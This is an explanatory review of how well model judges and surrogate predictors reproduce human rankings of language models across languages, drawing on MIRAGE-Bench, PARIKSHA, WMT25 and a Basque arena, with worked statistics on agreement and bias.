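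All these figures compare the surrogate with GPT-4o. Nobody compared it with human votes, so a tau of 0.909 shows that the surrogate imitates GPT-4o well, but not whether GPT-4o was right. If GPT-4o overrates OpenAI's models or misjudges Telugu, the surrogate will learn to do the same.

The figure is also little evidence of how well the forest would rank new generators. Of the 19 generators in the ranking, 17 were in the training set, so 136 of the 171 pairs consist of two generators from that set. For those pairs, the forest was trained on GPT-4o's strength for each generator.

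The published strengths can also be used to test a much cruder shortcut, reusing GPT-4o's ranking from one language in another. For German, its Spanish ranking puts 15 pairs in the wrong order, the same number as the surrogate, even though the surrogate had trained on German results for 17 of the generators. The French ranking gets 16 wrong and the English one 26. The shortcut works badly in Swahili, where the Spanish ranking gets 33 pairs wrong and the surrogate about 4, so the measurements do pick up differences between languages that a copied ranking misses.

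### Which measurements it needs

Thakur and colleagues retrained the surrogate with some of the measurements removed, in seven languages (Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu). The table gives the average tau with GPT-4o's ranking and the tau for Bengali, where the results differed most.

| Measurements used | Average of seven languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.896 | 0.867 |
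| Without Llama-3 8B's two scores | 0.876 | 0.866 |
| Without answer language and support | 0.903 | 0.867 |
| Only Llama-3 8B's two scores | 0.872 | 0.728 |

A difference of 0.02 is about two pairs out of 171, so on average the two scores from Llama-3 8B alone do nearly as well as all eleven measurements together. The other nine alone also do nearly as well. In Bengali, however, using only Llama's scores doubles the number of misordered pairs from about 11 to 23, perhaps because such a small model handles Bengali poorly. The other nine measurements, which take less compute, seem useful mainly in case Llama's scores are poor for a language.

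Dropping answer language and support helped slightly. This isn't surprising, because with so few generators to train on, every extra measurement increases the risk of fitting coincidences.

Cutting the number of verdicts did more harm, and tau fell roughly linearly as GPT-4o judged fewer questions or fewer pairs. However, the reference seems to be the ranking from all 100 questions and all pairs, so the test can't show whether 200 questions would have been better.

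### Generators it did not train on

To test the surrogate on unfamiliar generators, Thakur and colleagues used R-squared, which compares the errors in the predicted strengths with the spread of the true ones:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Perfect predictions give 1. Giving every held-out generator their average strength gives 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative number.

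Their main test held out Llama-3 70B and Gemma 1.1 2B, which they say they picked at random. The selection happened to favor the surrogate, because Llama-3 70B ranks third or fourth in nearly every language and Gemma 1.1 2B ranks close to last in most. R-squared was 0.97 in English and at least 0.79 in every other language except Yoruba, where it was 0.71.

The wide gap in strength between the two generators raises R-squared. In English, Llama-3 70B has a strength of 1.08 and Gemma 1.1 2B has −1.31. If the forest misses each by 0.2, R-squared is 0.97. The same errors would give an R-squared of only 0.15 for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 7B, which rank fourth and fifth in English with strengths of 0.69 and 0.26.

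A second test is closer to what happens when new models come out. Thakur and colleagues held out four generators at random, trained the statistical model on the other 15, and repeated this 50 times in the same seven languages. R-squared was between 0.95 and 0.97 on the training generators and far lower on the held-out ones.

| Language | Llama-3 70B and Gemma 1.1 2B held out | Four random generators held out |
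|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Bengali | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Finnish | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Telugu | 0.93 | 0.83 |

In Arabic, an R-squared of 0.50 corresponds to a typical error of very roughly 0.8 in strength, or 140 Elo points. An error that size could move Command R from fifth place to tenth. In Japanese and Russian, the surrogate was about as accurate as giving all four generators the same strength.

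These numbers may somewhat understate how well the surrogate performs. When the four generators are close in strength, even small errors produce a very negative R-squared, and a few such draws can pull down the average. Kendall's tau on the held-out generators alone would have been a better guide, but Thakur and colleagues report only R-squared. Still, they describe this test as the realistic one, and its results give little reason to trust the surrogate's ranking of a new generator in the middle of the table.

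Other statistical models did no better overall. Linear regression fitted the training generators almost perfectly but scored −26.53 on held-out ones in Korean, which is unsurprising given that it had twelve coefficients and only 15 generators to fit them to. Gradient-boosted trees scored 1.00 in training but −1.33 on held-out generators in Japanese. Support vector regression beat the forest in Bengali, Finnish and Russian but did much worse elsewhere. The main problem is probably that there are too few generators. Judging more questions doesn't fix this, because each generator still supplies only one row of data.

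Thakur and colleagues nevertheless used the surrogate to rank four newer generators, two from Meta's Llama-3.1 series and two from Google's Gemma-2 series. Gemma-2 27B came fourth overall and Llama-3.1 70B fifth. The researchers take the results as a sign that newer models are improving, although Llama-3.1 70B ranked two places below the older Llama-3 70B. The ranking might be right, but they report no GPT-4o verdicts to check it against. Comparing one new generator with the original 19 on 100 questions in one language takes 1,900 verdicts, which would have cost about $55 to $110 at the time.

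The surrogate also ranked some generators that the team had trained itself. A version of Mistral 7B trained on GPT-4o's answers came second, ahead of Llama-3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. It may have been that good, but the surrogate scores answers higher when they resemble GPT-4's, and training on the output of a closely related model is an obvious way to produce such answers. GPT-4o did not judge this model either.

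### Whether later predictors do better

More recent work has mostly tried to predict scores on benchmarks with answer keys, to avoid running a new model on every question. This work has data from far more models than MIRAGE-Bench had, but it has much the same problem. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and accuracy dropped markedly when the new model was stronger than those in the training set. A correction the team designed for this case brought only modest gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails where it is most needed, on new models of unknown ability.

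*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) presents a method that runs a new model on a well-chosen tenth of the questions and predicts its full score from the results of 30 other models. Leaving a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, out of training barely changed the tau between predicted and true rankings, from 0.81 to 0.80. But training on the weaker half of the models and testing on the strongest 30% lowered it from 0.84 to 0.51. On the same strong models, the average score on a random tenth of the questions, with no prediction, gave a tau of 0.76.

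This suggests that the surrogate could handle an unfamiliar company's model if that model's strength is within the range of the 19, though the surrogate would need more training generators than it has. But most leading models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, and the forest can't rate any of them above it.

Predictions improve when the predictor has some real scores for the new model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes BenchPress, which fills in missing entries in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. It assumes that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in that model's scores. For each of 27 models, the researchers trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure is probably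 too low, since the revealed scores seem to count as errors of zero.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts how a model will score using the text of earlier models' answers instead of their scores. It turns the answers into numerical summaries and can make predictions even if the models answered different questions.

In an arena, the equivalent of revealing a few scores is having the judge compare the new generator with some of the old ones. Comparing it with all 19 on all 11,195 MIRAGE-Bench questions takes 212,705 verdicts. At the highest price Lushtaku and colleagues report for their 2026 judges, these would cost just under $900, or perhaps several times that with the long passages. A surrogate made more sense in 2024, when the same verdicts would have cost at least $6,000.

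In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025), Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj try to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from how consistently it chooses when it acts as a judge. If it picks generator A over B in a share p of their contests, its consistency on that pair is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for an even split and 1 if it always picks the same generator. They reason that a strong model can tell good generators from bad ones and so keeps picking the same winner. Over 24 models, the correlation between average consistency and Elo rating was 0.91, and a straight-line fit predicted the ratings to within 35 points on average.

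Ramaswamy and colleagues apparently fitted that line to the same 24 models, so the error for a new model could be larger. The correlation fell to 0.12 among the strongest models. Consistency can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but it doesn't help rank the leaders, which often differ by less than 35 points.

### Training on people's ratings instead

If people have rated enough answers, a surrogate can use the same kind of measurements to predict their ratings directly instead of imitating another model. *MetaMetrics* (2024) combined existing measures in this way for tasks such as summarisation and translation. *AutoMetrics* (2025) needed only about 80 human-rated examples to improve rank correlation with human ratings by up to a third over earlier methods. It also warns that the automatic selection lets through measures that match the ratings only by coincidence, so experts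 need to remove them.

With small samples, such a predictor can be less accurate than the plain test scores. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used regression to predict human preferences from models' scores on a subset of test items, and tested the predictions on 21 held-out pairs. With 30 or more carefully chosen items, the regression did better than the plain scores. With randomly chosen items, it did worse at every size. Its accuracy was 0.08 lower with ten items and 0.05 lower with 200.

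*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) presents the closest multilingual counterpart to the MIRAGE-Bench surrogate. In that study, generators rewrote a text in another writer's style in ten languages, including Bengali, Frisian and Swahili. Three annotators rated each of about 2,000 rewrites per language. The predictor is closely related to the random forest and takes 32 measures as input, from counts of shared characters to scores from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

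On their scale, 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating, and 1 means as close to the other annotators as a single annotator gets. For style, the best single measures were text copied word for word and similarity according to a small language model, which took little compute and reached 0.43. Every model judge did worse on its own. All 32 measures together reached 0.78. The low-compute measures needed human ratings in each language to be useful, because the same similarity score went up with the style rating in most languages but down in Frisian and Japanese.

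Jangra and de Wynter kept the items in the training and test sets separate, but the same nine generators wrote the answers in both. Their results therefore show that cheap measurements can substitute for native speakers on new texts from generators already in the training set. They did not test the predictor on a generator absent from its training set, the case in which the MIRAGE-Bench surrogate did badly.

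## Do judges rank models as native speakers do?

GPT-4o's rankings in MIRAGE-Bench cover 18 languages, but nobody asked speakers of those languages whether they agreed. Researchers at Microsoft had people and a judge model assess the same answers in ten Indian languages in 2024, and the organisers of a translation conference did the same for a wider range of languages in 2025. A Basque team instead compared speakers' votes with benchmark scores.

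### Ten Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues ranked 30 generators, 12 to 20 of them in each language. Twenty were models for Indian languages, mostly small open models with extra training. The other ten were general models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B.

Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Each language has its own cultural questions because the prompts are not translations. One Kannada prompt, for example, asks why film actors don't rise in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states.

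Every pair of generators was compared on every prompt, and a tenth of the contests were repeated with the answers swapped, for a total of 21,690. Three native speakers voted on each contest in a smartphone app, choosing an answer or a tie and recording a spoken reason. They worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities, and earned 10 rupees per vote, which took about five minutes. At that rate, the votes took about 5,400 hours and cost about 650,000 rupees ($7,800). The model used as a judge was GPT-4-32K, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts longer texts, and it was given nearly the same instructions as the voters.

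The voters and the judge also scored 2,880 answers one at a time for language quality, task quality and *hallucination* (invented content). The table shows agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

| Task and prompts | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, all prompts | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Choosing, cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Choosing, health and finance prompts | 0.57 | 0.55 |
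| Scoring one answer, all prompts | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring, cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring, health and finance prompts | 0.49 | 0.37 |

For choices between two answers, the judge was probably further from replacing a native speaker than the table suggests. In the table, kappa is 0.54 between individual people and 0.49 between the judge and people. But the 0.49 seems to compare the judge with the combined vote of three people, which is less noisy than one person's vote and so easier to match. Suppose there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and people make their mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.54 then means that each person picks the better answer about 87% of the time, and a majority of three does so 95% of the time. A fourth speaker would have a kappa of about 0.66 with that majority, compared with the judge's 0.49, which would mean that the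 judge picks the better answer only 77% of the time. These numbers are rough because real votes include ties.

When choosing between two answers, the judge agreed with people less on cultural prompts, but people also agreed less with each other, so part of the drop may come from differences in taste. The scores for single answers are better evidence that the judge lacked cultural knowledge, because people agreed with each other about as well on cultural prompts as on the others (0.47 and 0.49), while the judge's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24.

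### From votes to rankings in PARIKSHA

For each language, Watts and colleagues computed one set of Elo ratings from the native speakers' votes and another from the language-model verdicts, using the same kind of fit as public arenas. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.76.

| Language | Generators | Tau, choosing | Pairs in a different order | Tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 13 | 0.85 | 6 of 78 | 0.75 |
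| Malayalam | 14 | 0.82 | 8 of 91 | 0.66 |
| Marathi | 12 | 0.82 | 6 of 66 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 20 | 0.80 | 19 of 190 | 0.67 |
| Odia | 14 | 0.78 | 10 of 91 | 0.53 |
| Kannada | 14 | 0.76 | 11 of 91 | 0.55 |
| Tamil | 14 | 0.71 | 13 of 91 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 15 | 0.70 | 16 of 105 | 0.91 |
| Punjabi | 13 | 0.69 | 12 of 78 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 15 | 0.66 | 18 of 105 | 0.43 |

Agreement on single contests can be a poor guide to agreement on the ranking. Watts and colleagues list Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi as the languages where the judge agreed least with people on who won, yet Marathi's tau is among the highest.

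An average tau of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds, because the generators differed so much in quality. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B ranked highest in most languages, small models with no special training in Indian languages, such as Llama-2 7B, ranked lowest, and the Indian models fell in between. If 14 generators were split into a top group of three, a middle group of eight and a bottom group of three, a judge might separate these groups correctly but order the generators within each at random. It would get all 57 pairs from different groups right and, on average, half of the other 34, giving a tau of 0.63. The judge in PARIKSHA had a higher tau in all ten languages, but only slightly higher in Bengali and Punjabi.

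GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the generators. People usually ranked it in the upper middle, while the judge ranked it near the top. Averaged over the languages, it ranked 1.4 places higher with the judge than with people, the largest rise among 11 widely tested generators. Watts and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, which seems likely, but self-preference doesn't explain why the judge also favored Google's Gemma 7B more than people did. GPT-4o is more closely related to the judge than Gemma is, but it already led most of the human rankings and had little room to rise.

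The judge also declared fewer ties than people did. When people had marked both answers as hallucinated, it still picked a winner in 87% of contests, compared with 53% for people. This isn't always a mistake, because one bad answer can be more useful than another. But in examples they examined, Watts and colleagues found that the judge picked a winner even when both answers were gibberish, and that it was misled by made-up claims stated confidently. Favoring such claims would raise the rankings of the generators that produce them.

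Two other possible causes, answer order and answer length, explained little of the difference between the judge and the voters. Both the judge and the voters kept the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the order of the answers changed. Both slightly preferred longer answers, the voters a bit more than the judge.

Scoring answers one at a time lowered tau in eight of the ten languages, and the average fell to 0.65. The judge gave higher scores than people did, overlooked grammatical mistakes and missed hallucinations. The annotators also found this task harder and had to search the web to check facts, which GPT-4 presumably did not do. In Telugu, however, tau rose from 0.70 to 0.91, and nothing in the design explains why.

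### What 20 prompts can show

In PARIKSHA, a generator in a field of 14 has 260 contests, not counting repeats, but these involve only 20 of its answers. A single garbled answer lowers an average generator's rating by roughly 20 Elo points. Having three voters per contest makes each result more reliable but doesn't add any prompts.

Applying Don-Yehiya and colleagues' calculation for English benchmarks to a direct comparison of two generators on 20 prompts suggests that the better one has to win about three quarters of the prompts to have an 80% chance of showing up as better. Twenty prompts are therefore enough to tell GPT-4o from Llama-2 7B, but far too few to rank two Indian models built on the same base.

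Differences in prompt difficulty matter less for the comparison between judge and people than for the rankings themselves. Both assessed the same answers, so a generator that happened to get easy prompts moved up in both rankings. The tau of 0.76 is therefore decent evidence that the judge assessed these answers roughly as native speakers did. It is weaker evidence that a judge's ranking on one set of prompts would match speakers' preferences on another, which is what most people using such rankings want to know. That agreement would probably be lower.

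The differences between languages also call for caution. Among 14 generators, moving one by five places changes tau by 0.11, more than half of the gap between Bengali and Gujarati. The evidence of a problem is stronger for Bengali than for most languages because Bengali came last on both tasks. For questions about culture in general, the study's 100 prompts across ten languages are a much better basis than the ten prompts in any one language.

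### Thirteen judges in the WMT25 task

PARIKSHA tested one judge, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested 13, including GPT 4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were new at the time. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs shared tasks in which teams test their systems on the same data. This one covered 30 languages and five kinds of work: translation, linguistic puzzles, open-ended questions, summaries of reviews written in several languages, and judging. No team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran 20 well-known models themselves.

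The puzzles have answer keys. For the other kinds of output, people and the judges scored the same sample. The open-ended questions were originally in English; language models adapted them to each language and country, and people corrected the results. Raters then scored 16 generators' answers to 46 questions in each of ten languages. They gave each answer separate scores from 1 to 7 for following the instructions, sounding natural and being coherent, and the judges used the same scales.

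Kocmi and colleagues report human scores for summaries in 12 languages, with 18 per language from each of 17 generators. The raters had to be proficient in the language, but not necessarily native speakers. They read machine translations of reviews written in languages they didn't know, so they could miss an error in a summary if the translation contained the same one.

The table shows how often each judge ordered two generators as people did. A share of 0.95 corresponds to a tau of 0.90, and guessing gives a share of 0.50. The translation figures are averages over 16 language pairs and use a softer version of the measure that accounts for how certain the order of two systems is.

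| Judge | Open-ended answers | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.95 | – | 0.82 |
| Command A (111B) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

On open-ended answers, the two best judges ordered only about six of the 120 pairs of generators differently from people. This is a strong result because the ten best generators were so close, with average human scores between 5.87 and 6.13. Even if all six disagreements were among those ten, the judges still matched people on about 39 of their 45 pairs. Small judges did much worse, and Mistral 7B was little better than chance.

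The same judges were far less reliable on individual answers. Kocmi and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question and checked whether each judge agreed with people on which was better, or that the two were equal. The best judges agreed with people on 57% of pairs and Mistral 7B on 45%. Most of the large judges did worst on naturalness, with agreement between 50% and 55%. People's scores also separated the generators most on naturalness, so a judge that can't detect stilted phrasing misses a good part of what speakers notice.

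On summaries, agreement about individual answers was lower still, at 51% for the best judge. GPT 4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the output of several generators, yet it ordered 91% of generator pairs as people did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges get the ranking right by picking up features of the text that merely correlate with quality. The ranking may also have been easy because the generators differed widely in quality. Mistral 7B's summaries averaged 3.48 points, while those of the leaders averaged about 6. Even Mistral 7B, when used as a judge, ordered 71% of the pairs correctly.

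### The answer depends on the language

The figures for open-ended answers and summaries appear to pool all the languages, which can hide a judge's mistakes in individual languages. Suppose people score generator A 0.2 points above generator B in all ten languages. The judge's scores put A ahead by 0.5 in five languages and B ahead by 0.1 in the other five. A's average lead is still 0.2, so the pooled ranking matches the human one even though the judge ranks the two generators wrongly in five languages.

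For the summaries, a ranking in each language would not have helped much, because 18 summaries were too few to separate the generators. In nine of the 12 languages, people's scores reliably showed only that Mistral 7B was last, and in a tenth they did not reliably separate any generators. The scores separated more generators only in Hindi and Egyptian Arabic. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 5 and all the others scored below. TowerPlus 72B, a multilingual model, scored 2.49 in Egyptian Arabic and 5.58 in Spanish.

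Kocmi and colleagues report the judges' agreement with human raters on translation by language. The raters marked the errors in each translation and, for most language pairs, scored it out of 100. The table gives the softer measure of agreement on ranking for seven of the 16 language pairs.

| Translation | GPT 4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
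| Czech to German | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| English to Korean | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| English to Japanese | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| English to Maasai | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The amount of text available in a language doesn't predict these figures very well. Icelandic has only a few hundred thousand speakers, but the judges did better on it than on Japanese, probably because the Icelandic translations differed more in quality. In Icelandic, people gave 78 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 to GPT 4.1 and 48 to Claude, compared with 86, 84 and 79 in Japanese.

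Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.20 in Egyptian Arabic is much worse than guessing and means that it reversed most of the human ranking. According to Kocmi and colleagues, most models wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian, and people marked them down for it. Llama probably treated any fluent Arabic as good Arabic and so rewarded those models.

Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, is the only African language in this comparison, and every judge was close to guessing on it. The translations were so bad that there was little to rank, with people giving Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 points out of 100 and Claude 8. On individual translations, ten of the 12 judges had the same agreement with people, 49%, while GPT 4.1 reached 54% and Claude 56%. The 49% is probably the score for declaring every pair a tie, since the method lets each judge treat small differences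 in its scores as ties. If so, those ten judges' scores gave no usable information about which of two Maasai translations was better.

### The 2026 edition

WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) describes the second edition of the task, held in October 2026 for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It lists 24 test languages, including Yoruba, Haitian Creole, Central Kurdish and Bhojpuri. The organisers planned to combine automatic and human evaluation, and to give each team's main entry priority if money for human raters ran short.

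*Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes one team's entry, a version of Qwen3 8B, and its official scores on the open-ended questions. Three language models judged the answers by voting on whether each one met the requirements of the prompt. The entry passed 91.4% of the time in English, ranking second of seven teams, and 47.8% of the time in Finnish, ranking sixth.

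Sant and colleagues also scored the entry themselves with a single judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The two methods agreed on the order of 42 of the 45 pairs among the ten languages that the team had trained for. This shows that different judges can agree about where a model is weak, but not that speakers of Finnish or Slovak would agree with them, because judges that misread a language in similar ways would also match each other. Sant and colleagues didn't check Gemma's scores against people and treat them only as a diagnostic.

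Small judges may have improved since 2025. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models, cites the findings of a WMT26 task on evaluating translations, which are published under a title that calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators". However, open-ended answers may be harder to judge than translations.

### Basque votes and Basque benchmarks

The Basque arena of Sainz and colleagues had far more prompts than PARIKSHA because the participants wrote their own. Anyone who spoke Basque could take part after registering their education and level of Basque. Most participants had a university degree and high or native proficiency. They chose the answer with better content and the answer in better Basque, and if these choices conflicted, they also picked the better answer overall.

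Most of the generators were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Sainz and colleagues had trained in different ways, alongside a 70B version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the votes with the generators' scores on benchmarks that have answer keys, such as exams, trivia and language tests. This tests whether benchmarks can substitute for voters, which would require questions in the language but no judge.

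The average score on the Basque benchmarks had a Spearman correlation above 0.80 with the arena ranking. Tests that researchers wrote in Basque correlated with the ranking more strongly than tests they translated from English. Average scores on the English benchmarks correlated only weakly with the ranking, and scores on the Spanish ones did not correlate with it. A model's English or Spanish scores were therefore poor predictors of how Basque speakers would rank it.

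As in PARIKSHA, the wide range of quality among the models helped produce agreement. The original Llama 3.1 8B had 722 Elo points and GPT-4o had 1188. Among the best generators, however, the benchmarks and the votes disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque benchmark, averaging 85.5% to 81.5%, but voters put GPT-4o ahead by 35 points, enough to win about 55% of their contests. The 90% error intervals don't overlap, so GPT-4o's lead is unlikely to be chance. The lead came from content, since voters saw almost no difference in the quality of the two models' Basque.

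The benchmarks also did not reflect most of the benefit of one kind of training. Adding example instructions and answers to the Basque training text raised the arena ratings of some versions by nearly 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of contests against the version trained without them. Those versions' benchmark scores barely changed. Multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows, while voters also responded to how well it answered a request.

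The team has published the votes, so anyone can run a judge on the same pairs of answers. These thousands of votes on real users' prompts would test a judge in a low-resource language more rigorously than 20 prompts can.

### Have judges improved since PARIKSHA?

In both PARIKSHA and the WMT25 task, judges matched people's rankings of models much better than people's opinions of individual answers. The two studies seem to conflict on how well scoring answers one at a time works. It gave an average tau of 0.65 in PARIKSHA, while the best WMT25 judges reached 0.90 with it on open-ended answers.

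Better judges are probably part of the reason, but the designs differ too. PARIKSHA's figure is an average of ten rankings, each based on 20 answers per generator, while the WMT25 figure appears to come from one ranking based on 460. When Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement separately for each language pair in translation, GPT 4.1's average share of 0.83 corresponded to a tau of about 0.66, close to PARIKSHA's. This doesn't prove that judges didn't improve between 2023 and 2025, because translation is a different task and the measure is softer, but it suggests that much of the apparent progress comes from pooling languages.

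Judges also find it harder to match native speakers' rankings of close competitors than either study's averages suggest. Many of PARIKSHA's comparisons were probably between a fluent answer and a barely readable one. As models improve in Bengali or Punjabi, such easy comparisons will become rarer, and judges will need to notice smaller differences to do equally well.

Newer models don't necessarily judge style as speakers do. Jangra and de Wynter found that a simple measure of copied text predicted speakers' ratings of style better than even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did.

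## Can judge votes reproduce the ratings of a public arena?

Some arenas publish their contests together with the votes, so researchers can test a judge directly. They have it compare the same pairs of answers, fit ratings to its verdicts and check these against the ratings from the votes. The verdicts often differ from the votes, but the generators can still come out in nearly the same order, as in PARIKSHA, where tau averaged 0.76. Random mistakes average out over many verdicts, but collecting more verdicts doesn't remove a bias towards one generator.

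### Random errors and steady ones

Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in a share p of contests, and the judge gets each contest wrong with probability e, whichever generator won the vote. The judge then picks A when A won the vote and the judge is right, or when B won and the judge is wrong. Its win rate for A is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.60 and e = 0.30, this gives 0.54. A stays ahead for any e below 0.5, but here its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. The number of contests needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting A's lead takes (10/4)², or about six, times as many judge verdicts as human votes. The verdicts are affordable at less than half a cent each.

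If the judge also has a consistent bias against A that lowers A's win rate by another 5 percentage points, from 54% to 49%, B ranks first. Collecting more verdicts from this judge would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Judge votes also tilt toward one model when the judge makes more mistakes in one direction than in the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the general formula, with a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose the judge misses 10% of A's wins but wrongly gives A 30% of B's wins. If people prefer A in a share p of contests, the judge picks A in 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) of them. When people prefer A in only 40% of contests, the judge still picks A in 54%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two error rates to illustrate the bias in a judge that marks answers right or wrong.

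Fiedler found such a reversal when a judge marked single answers to exam questions. In maths, the true accuracies of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points. On biology questions, the same judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did clearly better with Qwen's. Its error rate therefore depended on which model it was marking, and the simple formula is valid only if that rate is constant.

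Changing the judge can reorder a whole leaderboard. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard is 79% with one judge and 49% with another, which moves it from second place to eighth. The difference is much larger than the margins of error, which are 2 to 2.5 points.

### More verdicts from the same judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much extra verdicts help. They used 4,000 contests that LMArena had collected in 2025, involving nine generators and each with a human vote for one side. Five judges compared the answers in every contest in both orders. One preregistered hypothesis was that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

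They then looked at 23 pairs of generators in which voters had preferred one by at least 60% to 40%. They drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 contests from each pair and recorded the smallest sample size that identified the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time.

| Source | Kappa | Tau | Pairs settled with 25 | Pairs not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | – | – | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
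| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3 | 16 |

With the two best judges, 25 verdicts were enough for nearly every pair, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes. The formula predicts the opposite because it assumes that every vote is correct, but a vote is one visitor's choice and can be wrong. Suppose most readers would prefer A's answer on 75% of prompts, a single voter picks the better answer 70% of the time, and the judge picks it 80% of the time. A then wins 60% of the votes and 65% of the judge's verdicts. The judge and the voter agree on only 62% of contests, a kappa of 0.19, but the verdicts show A's lead more clearly than the votes do.

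Luna failed to settle 16 of the 23 pairs, apparently mainly because it favored Anthropic's generators. It gave them a win rate about 25 percentage points higher than voters did, and voters had put all three of them in the last three places. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so they can't tell whether the model or that setting caused the bias.

The results were similar outside English. Haiku's tau was 0.94 on the English contests and 0.89 on the 1,471 contests in other languages, while Luna's was 0.11 and 0.17. The non-English figures pool all the other languages, so a failure in one of them could easily go unnoticed.

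When there are no human votes to check against, a common precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. In Han and Kim's test, this helped only when one of the judges was bad. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 of 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring them to agree would not have removed the error. Luna gave a statistically clear result for 14 pairs and was right about seven. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors but left a result for only eight pairs. Without human votes, a researcher would not know which of these cases applied.

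### Tuning the judge

A judge consists of a model and a set of choices about how to use it: its instructions, the form of its verdict, its temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) and whether it compares each pair in both orders. Earlier benchmarks changed several of these choices at once, which made it hard to tell which mattered.

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested 4,480 judges that combined 80 sets of instructions, seven open models, four temperatures, and showing the answers in one order or both. Ranking a full set of generators on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard with every judge would have cost about $2 million. The team spent about $2,000 by checking verdicts against individual votes from Chatbot Arena and dropping weak judges early. All 4,480 judges were tested on 400 contests, the most promising 1,200 judges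 on 1,200 contests, and the best 400 of those on 3,548 contests.

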